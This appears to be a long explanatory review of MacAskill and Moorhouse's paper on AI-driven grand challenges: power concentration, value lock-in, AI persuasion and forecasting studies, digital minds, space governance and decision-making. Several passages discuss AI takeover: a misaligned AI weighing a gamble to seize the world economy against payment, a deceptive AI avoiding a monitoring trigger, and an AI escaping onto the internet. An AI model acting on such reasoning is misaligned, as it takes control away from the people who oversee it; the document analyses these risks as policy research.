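The example leaves out exchange between economies, such as followers copying a leader's technology or buying its machines. Growth this fast must also level off eventually, and a follower on the same path would reach the same plateau one period later. A temporary lead therefore becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to keep others from catching up. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a leader could do this by signing exclusive deals for rare earth minerals and power-generation sites, building solar farms on the high seas, filing patents on an unprecedented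 scale or shaping regulations to suit itself. They also worry that authoritarian countries might grow faster than democracies by saving more of their output and ignoring environmental rules.

Some people want a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as highly skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. A project with no rivals would have less reason to cut corners on safety. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that it could also concentrate power, and it would make the exclusive access described by Davidson and colleagues easier to obtain. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead want data centres and the semiconductor supply chain spread across democratic countries, and frontier AI available to many parties. However, wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse AI to develop weapons.

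### Value lock-in

Dictatorships often end when supporters lose faith or a leader dies. An AI-run regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy a text unchanged. Readers have drawn very different rules from the same scripture, and a saved model would also have to apply old values to situations nobody foresaw. But copying a model preserves the interpreter as well as the text, so it could hold a regime to its original aims more closely than any document can.

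AI surveillance and lie detection would make dissenters easier to find. Governments already use AI to analyse video, and researchers are testing it for lie detection. The same tools could expose someone planning a coup or a biological attack, so banning them would remove a possible safeguard.

Binding commitments could also do both good and harm. Advanced AI might make a power-sharing deal between the United States and China credible. The two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies in a way that each could verify, or appoint an AI to enforce it. But an agreement that nobody can break may stay in force after both sides stop wanting it. A country could also commit itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliation would hurt its own people.

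Lock-in on the largest scale would come through a global government. One country or coalition might become stronger than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger global institutions so that they could stop racing each other. A world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time, because it would not face the more adaptable rivals that tend to overtake rigid regimes.

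### Public reasoning

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe four ways AI could damage public reasoning. The best known is super-persuasion, where AI argues so well that its users can spread even wild falsehoods. Propagandists already spend perhaps $10 billion a year, and digital advertisers hundreds of billions. The second is stubbornness. People who know that AI can argue for anything may stop listening to arguments, including good ones. Third, AI could help people design more viral ideologies, which are harmful ideas that spread easily, such as the belief in witches that led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Fourth, society might ignore important truths that AI discovers, because of inertia, vested interests or distrust. A campaign that taught the public to distrust AI would protect people from super-persuasion, but it would also make them more stubborn and more likely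 to ignore those truths.

MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to improve reasoning overall. AI fact-checkers could quickly add context to misleading claims, as Community Notes does now on X, and discuss a hard question for as long as a user wanted. AI forecasters could earn trust by building a public record of accurate predictions, and AI advisers could help governments foresee the effects of their policies. They also assume that people will prefer honest and reliable models, so a competitive market will reward companies that make them.

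When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote the paper, the evidence on AI persuasion was fairly reassuring. They cite a 2024 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues that found evidence of a logarithmic scaling law for political persuasion, in which each tenfold increase in a model's scale adds about the same small amount of persuasiveness. They also describe a trial in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted for a couple of months. Later research found that AI may also be able to argue people into conspiracy theories.

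### Persuasion experiments since the paper

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) later ran much larger experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In these, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to win them over to a set position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, which somewhat eases the worry about narrowly targeted propaganda.

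Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. But accuracy suffered. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the factual claims it produced were inaccurate. The false claims did not seem to cause the extra persuasion, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more convincing. The researchers also used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies, which made a small, freely available model about as effective as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Leading AI companies may therefore be unable to keep persuasive AI to themselves.

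*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI with ordinary campaign material. It reports that, in an experiment on immigration and the minimum wage, chatbots moved opinion by 0.203 scale points and short videos of human advocates moved it by 0.135. Watching a 30-to-60-second video is quite different from having a conversation, so a better test would have the human advocates argue in the same format as the AI.

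In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran that test across 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

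| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a second round, in which 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. AI also raised more money, increasing donations to Save the Children by 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7p for professional canvassers.

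Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. But a brief effect can be enough when someone has to act only once. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by up to 19.7 percentage points in the main results. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. AI could therefore help a campaign mobilise its supporters without converting many opponents.

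This evidence is stronger than what MacAskill and Moorhouse had, but it falls well short of showing that AI can make anyone believe anything. The researchers recruited participants through paid surveys, and few people may otherwise choose to spend ten minutes debating policy with a chatbot. Still, 48% of those who initially opposed the AI's position supported it by the end of the conversation. The result that most challenges MacAskill and Moorhouse's optimism is that participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims, because a market can't reward honesty that its customers don't notice. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05.

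### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting offers a better check on honesty, because predictions can eventually be compared with what happened. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A system from Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that works with the superforecasters, objected that their predictions dated from 2024, so improving AI systems were being compared with a statistical extrapolation of old human results.

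A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoided that problem by using current human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. When humans and bots were ranked individually, professionals still took the top four places.

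Governments facing a grand challenge would need conditional forecasts, such as how signing a treaty would change the risk of war or how taxing robots would affect wages. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, but listed conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are also harder to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy that wasn't chosen.

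## What does the paper propose for digital minds, space and decision-making?

MacAskill and Moorhouse make detailed proposals for only two of the grand challenges, digital minds and space governance. Most of their other advice aims to improve decision-making in general, because better decisions would help with every challenge, including unforeseen ones.

### Digital minds

A digital mind is an AI system or other software being that may have interests that matter morally. Scientists don't know what makes a brain conscious, let alone a computer, so companies may soon create vast numbers of AIs without knowing whether any of them can suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the concept of consciousness may be confused. Biologists explained life without finding an essence that all living things share, and researchers may likewise have to rework the question of consciousness before they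 can answer it.

A reliable test for consciousness would still leave hard moral questions. An operator can delete a digital mind and later restore it from a saved copy with its memories intact, so it is unclear what would count as its death. It is also unclear how much moral weight a thousand nearly identical copies should get, or which preferences a company should be allowed to give a being it designs.

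Companies have conflicting commercial reasons to influence how AIs present themselves. Customers want companions, romantic partners and convincing imitations of dead relatives, so some companies will probably build AIs that act as if they have feelings. But an AI that seems to have feelings may also seem to have rights, which would be inconvenient for its owner. A company could instead train it to deny being sentient or to say that it prefers to serve. Either kind of training could work whether or not the AI feels anything, so what it says about itself is weak evidence of whether it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory farming, where chickens have no say in how they are bred, and those bred for meat now grow about four times as fast as in the 1950s.

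If digital minds have moral standing, they seem to deserve political representation. A rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give the most power to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest. An AI that began with 1,000 copies and doubled them daily would outnumber humanity in 23 days. Giving one vote to each model would remove the incentive to copy, but copies with different experiences might come to want different things.

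MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work now is research into which rights for AIs would be desirable, and under what conditions. They do not want to grant as many rights as possible, but they see a case for rights to own property, to make contracts with people or other AIs, and even to sue humans for harm under tort law. They also consider a right to leave a situation permanently, which would forbid operators from reloading a saved copy that had objected to being reloaded.

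MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest minimum standards for the minds that people are allowed to create. A sentient AI would have to be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse a task for good reasons and say that it wants to leave. Governments might ban some designs, such as simulations of living people made without their consent. That ban could also prevent blackmail in which someone threatens to torture a simulation of the victim or the victim's family.

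MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that regulation should not depend on agreement about which systems are conscious, because people are unlikely to reach it. Regulators would then need another way to decide which systems the regulation covers. Behaviour, the obvious criterion, is unreliable because companies can train a system to behave as if it were conscious or as if it were not.

Giving AIs legal rights could make AI takeover less likely. An AI that can earn money and pursue its goals openly has less reason to deceive people or seize power. But property and votes would also give misaligned AIs more power to start with, and humans could lose control gradually as AIs legally acquired more. Concern for AI welfare might also rule out some methods of aligning and controlling AIs. The net effect on risk depends partly on whether an AI would prefer a modest but certain gain to a risky attempt to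 seize full control.

MacAskill took up that question in a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He proposed that developers train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, pay them for their work and offer rewards, perhaps $1 million, for evidence that they are misaligned. In his example, an AI has a 50% chance of taking over a world economy worth $1 quadrillion. If it values every dollar equally, it will not give up the attempt for less than about $500 trillion. The table compares this AI with two that are risk-averse in different ways. In each case, the AI already has $1 million, which it would keep even if a takeover attempt failed.

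| How the AI values money | Smallest payment it would accept instead of the gamble |
|---|---|
| Every dollar is worth the same | about $500 trillion |
| Every doubling of wealth is worth the same | about $32 billion |
| Each doubling is worth half as much as the one before | about $1 million |

An affordable deal therefore requires an AI that is strongly risk-averse. MacAskill thinks AIs acquire some risk aversion from human writing, but developers would have to strengthen it and verify that they had. That is itself an alignment problem. The hope is that developers could get this trait right even if they got the AI's other goals wrong.

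The AI would also have to believe the offer. It can't sue a company that breaks its word, and it can't easily tell a real offer from a test that researchers have already run 10,000 times. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin mentions two possible remedies, dedicated nonprofits that would make the promises credible and "honesty strings" (phrases that a company commits never to use deceptively).

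These ideas were far from law or common practice at the time. MacAskill said that society lacked the legal infrastructure for contracts with AIs. According to Wiblin's summary, MacAskill thought almost no one was taking AI rights and welfare seriously, but he expected them to become mainstream concerns within five years.

### Space

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a country or company with a temporary lead in AI could gain territory in the Solar System and keep benefiting from it after the lead is gone. Russia similarly increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours, and it still benefits from that land. Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output (they give two billionths, more than four times too much), and many materials that are scarce here are abundant on asteroids and other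 planets. A leader could therefore come to dominate its rivals without attacking them or even making them poorer. It would also have the higher ground, because latecomers would still have to lift their equipment out of Earth's gravity.

The size of the advantage depends on how fast industry in space can grow. If it doubled every year, a leader with a five-year head start would have 32 times as much industry as its nearest rival. Both might eventually reach the same physical limits, but the leader's larger share could become permanent if the law let the first to arrive keep whatever it claimed.

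Other stars could come next. A probe would not need to carry people, only information and enough machinery to start building. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that roughly 10 billion galaxies are within reach, and that accelerating 10 billion probes of 1 kg each to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. The kinetic energy of an object at such speeds is:

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

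At 99% of light speed, γ is about 7.09, so each probe needs about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules and all of them together need 5.5 × 10²⁷. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so it emits that total in about 14 seconds. This is a minimum, because it assumes no waste and no braking. To brake, even a perfect rocket that used light as its exhaust would have to set off with about 14 kg for every kilogram it brought to a stop, which raises the total to a little over three minutes of the Sun's output. At its current rate of energy use, humanity would need almost nine million years to supply even the energy for a launch without braking, so an enormous solar industry would have to be built first.

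MacAskill and Moorhouse expect settled star systems to be easier to defend than to attack. Because of the long distances, an attack would take a lot of resources and gain little. Defenders could also surround a system with dust. An attacker travelling at 99% of light speed would hit each gram of it with as much energy as 130,000 tonnes of TNT releases. The attacker could slow down before reaching the dust, but that would take fuel and give defenders time to respond. If defence is easier, whoever settles a star system first could keep it indefinitely. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard analysis of this, so their view is a guess about technology that nobody has built.

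MacAskill and Moorhouse propose limits on claiming resources in space. Governments could ban their ownership or use, require United Nations approval, or agree on looser norms. The limits could be temporary, or they could be "if-then" agreements that apply only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. If-then agreements should be easier to accept, because countries would give up nothing in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want missions beyond the Solar System to require broad international consent. They think a new treaty could include this requirement without much opposition, since few people are paying attention to the issue.

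MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major space agreements by around 2027, based mainly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. That now looks optimistic. The obvious occasion was UNISPACE IV, a United Nations summit proposed for 2027, the 60th anniversary of the Outer Space Treaty. The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) discussed it in Vienna in June 2026. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that many countries supported a 2027 summit but the committee did not reach consensus. Austria had offered to pay much of the cost, but that would still have left a shortfall.

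An automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026) shows that the Italian chair then proposed settling the summit's aims, date and finances through a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a country objects by a deadline. Italy would then take the outcome to the General Assembly. The *UNISPACE IV negotiating document*, drawn up by the UN's space office (UNOOSA), proposes opening the summit with a two-day high-level segment of the committee's next annual session. An agreement to hold the summit would still leave countries a long way from a binding treaty.

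The committee has 110 members and decides everything by consensus, so any member can block a clause on interstellar missions. According to Martinez, its work slowed in 2026 partly because the United States rejected the term "developing countries" and China wanted to keep it. The committee also failed to agree on its own report, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027. Space resources are still under discussion, so people who want limits have more time to argue for them, but countries and companies also have time to start mining and set precedents.

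### Better decisions

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the order in which AI applications arrive is not fixed, so people can build the helpful ones early. They suggest assistants that check arguments in real time, AI forecasters, policy advisers and tutors for politicians. Officials also need permission to use such tools. In March 2025, a British or American civil servant doing sensitive work could not easily use the best models available to the public. Governments could relax their rules, sign confidentiality agreements with AI companies and start training staff.

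Developers also have to decide what an AI should do in rare situations with very high stakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. If the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional, how confident must the AI be that it is unconstitutional before refusing? They want developers to settle such questions in advance in model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. They also want AIs to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. If countries could verify that a rival's AI followed its specification, they could better judge how threatening it was, which could make treaties easier.

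These documents give the people who write them a lot of power. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill said that a handful of people inside a few AI companies were shaping what could become the personality of most of the world's workforce. He wanted AIs to have broad "prosocial drives", such as encouraging users to consider how a choice affects others, rather than obey every order or promote a particular moral view. Wiblin replied that many people would find it creepy for an AI to weigh their request against its plan to improve them. MacAskill also wanted the US government to require every frontier company to have a constitution for its AI and to give the government strong evidence that the AI follows it and has no hidden goals. That rule would leave open who writes the constitution and what goes into it.

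MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger point to help people notice when an intelligence explosion begins, such as when AI has automated 50% of the labour of machine learning researchers. Without one, a series of modest advances might never prompt a response. The definition of the trigger matters because measures of automation differ. Anthropic's 26% figure for August 2026, for example, counts research work done by AI with little supervision, not the share of researchers' labour that AI has replaced.

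MacAskill has since made the idea more concrete. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested that a panel of eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, perhaps with some sceptics, could decide when the threshold had been reached. Governments would then hold an international convention to plan the coming years. Colbourn, commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum announcement, objected that by the time anyone verified that such a condition had been met, a dangerous AI might already have escaped onto the internet. Moorhouse agreed that a deceptive AI might learn what the trigger was and avoid setting it off, but said most of the if-then policies he had in mind were not mainly meant to address AI takeover.

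How well rules and tools work also depends on who uses them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want investors, customers, journalists and voters to favour responsible AI companies and politicians. They suggest that governments pay AI experts more and stop rejecting skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. Machine learning researchers could form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed red lines. The researchers would have to act soon, because a strike would have little effect once AI could do their work, and by the 50% trigger the union would already have lost much of its bargaining power.

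### Slowing the explosion, or starting it sooner

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways to slow an intelligence explosion. The first is for a leading country or alliance to get far enough ahead that it can slow down and still lead, while promising to share power and benefits with the others. MacAskill and his colleagues later tried to design the best version of an AI project run by several countries, mostly democracies. He told Wiblin that any one democracy might turn authoritarian, but five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20% chance of turning authoritarian, all five would do so about once in 3,000 cases. Their chances would not be independent, though, since the same AI could tempt leaders in every member country. MacAskill also admits there is a "huge tension" between such a project and his worries about concentrated power.

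The second way is regulation, such as requiring safety tests before an AI is released or granting welfare rights to AIs that may have moral standing. These rules could be worthwhile in themselves and also reduce the peak speed of development. But without international agreement, they could simply give an advantage to countries that ignored them.

The third proposal is to start the intelligence explosion earlier. Its speed depends partly on how many chips exist when AI takes over AI research and how many software improvements remain to be found. Suppose software can become at most a million times more efficient. If people have found a thousandfold improvement when AI takes over, the software feedback loop can add only another thousandfold, compared with 100,000-fold if they had found only a tenfold improvement. Faster progress on algorithms now could therefore make the explosion smaller and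 slower, and give people more time with useful AI advice before the hardest decisions.

In a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's announcement, Colbourn called this a "terrible and reckless idea" because nobody knows at what point AI will start improving itself rapidly. Moorhouse agreed it would be reckless if it accidentally made a software-driven explosion sooner or more likely. This is a large concession, because the proposal is to bring the explosion forward. He wanted better measures of how much AI is speeding up research, with companies reporting the results. Elsewhere in the thread, he said people shouldn't focus on speeding up frontier AI in general. An earlier explosion would also leave less time for most of the other preparations, such as treaties and new institutions, which take years.

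MacAskill still supported the idea in February 2026. He told 80,000 Hours that, other things being equal, he wanted faster algorithmic progress so that AI would automate its own research while the world had fewer chips. This was part of his answer to listeners who asked why he wasn't campaigning for a pause. Colbourn had noted that the paper never mentions a pause, and Moorhouse conceded that it should perhaps have emphasised the option more. MacAskill opposed an immediate ban on new training runs because China, Meta and xAI could catch up with the leading companies, some of which he considers more careful, while everyone kept stockpiling chips. If one developer then broke the pause, progress could be faster than before.

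MacAskill did favour slowing or pausing once AI reaches roughly human level in AI research, because progress would then be fastest and most dangerous, AI could help with safety work, and researchers could study systems only one generation away from the most dangerous ones. But a pause at that stage could let weaker companies catch up, and there would be more chips than there are now. His case for waiting therefore depends on governments being more willing to act by then and on AI having become useful enough to make up for the added danger. He thought limiting the supply of chips was more promising than banning training, though factories and power stations could still be ready to restart. He also supported tracking each country's computing power, and at one point imagined the United States and China taking chips to Switzerland and destroying them together.

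MacAskill now also recommends a broader goal he calls viatopia, a state of society from which people can steer towards a future at least 90% as good as the best one possible, without first agreeing on what that future looks like. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked whether the idea was vacuous. MacAskill said it was meant as a framework for organising people's thinking, and argued that attempts to describe utopia directly have a poor record.

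By October 2026 he was also discussing how donors could prepare. In Forethought's podcast episode on philanthropy, he and Mia Taylor argued that wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving, and discussed the worries they might have about doing so. They also considered how charitable money might be spent once superintelligence exists.
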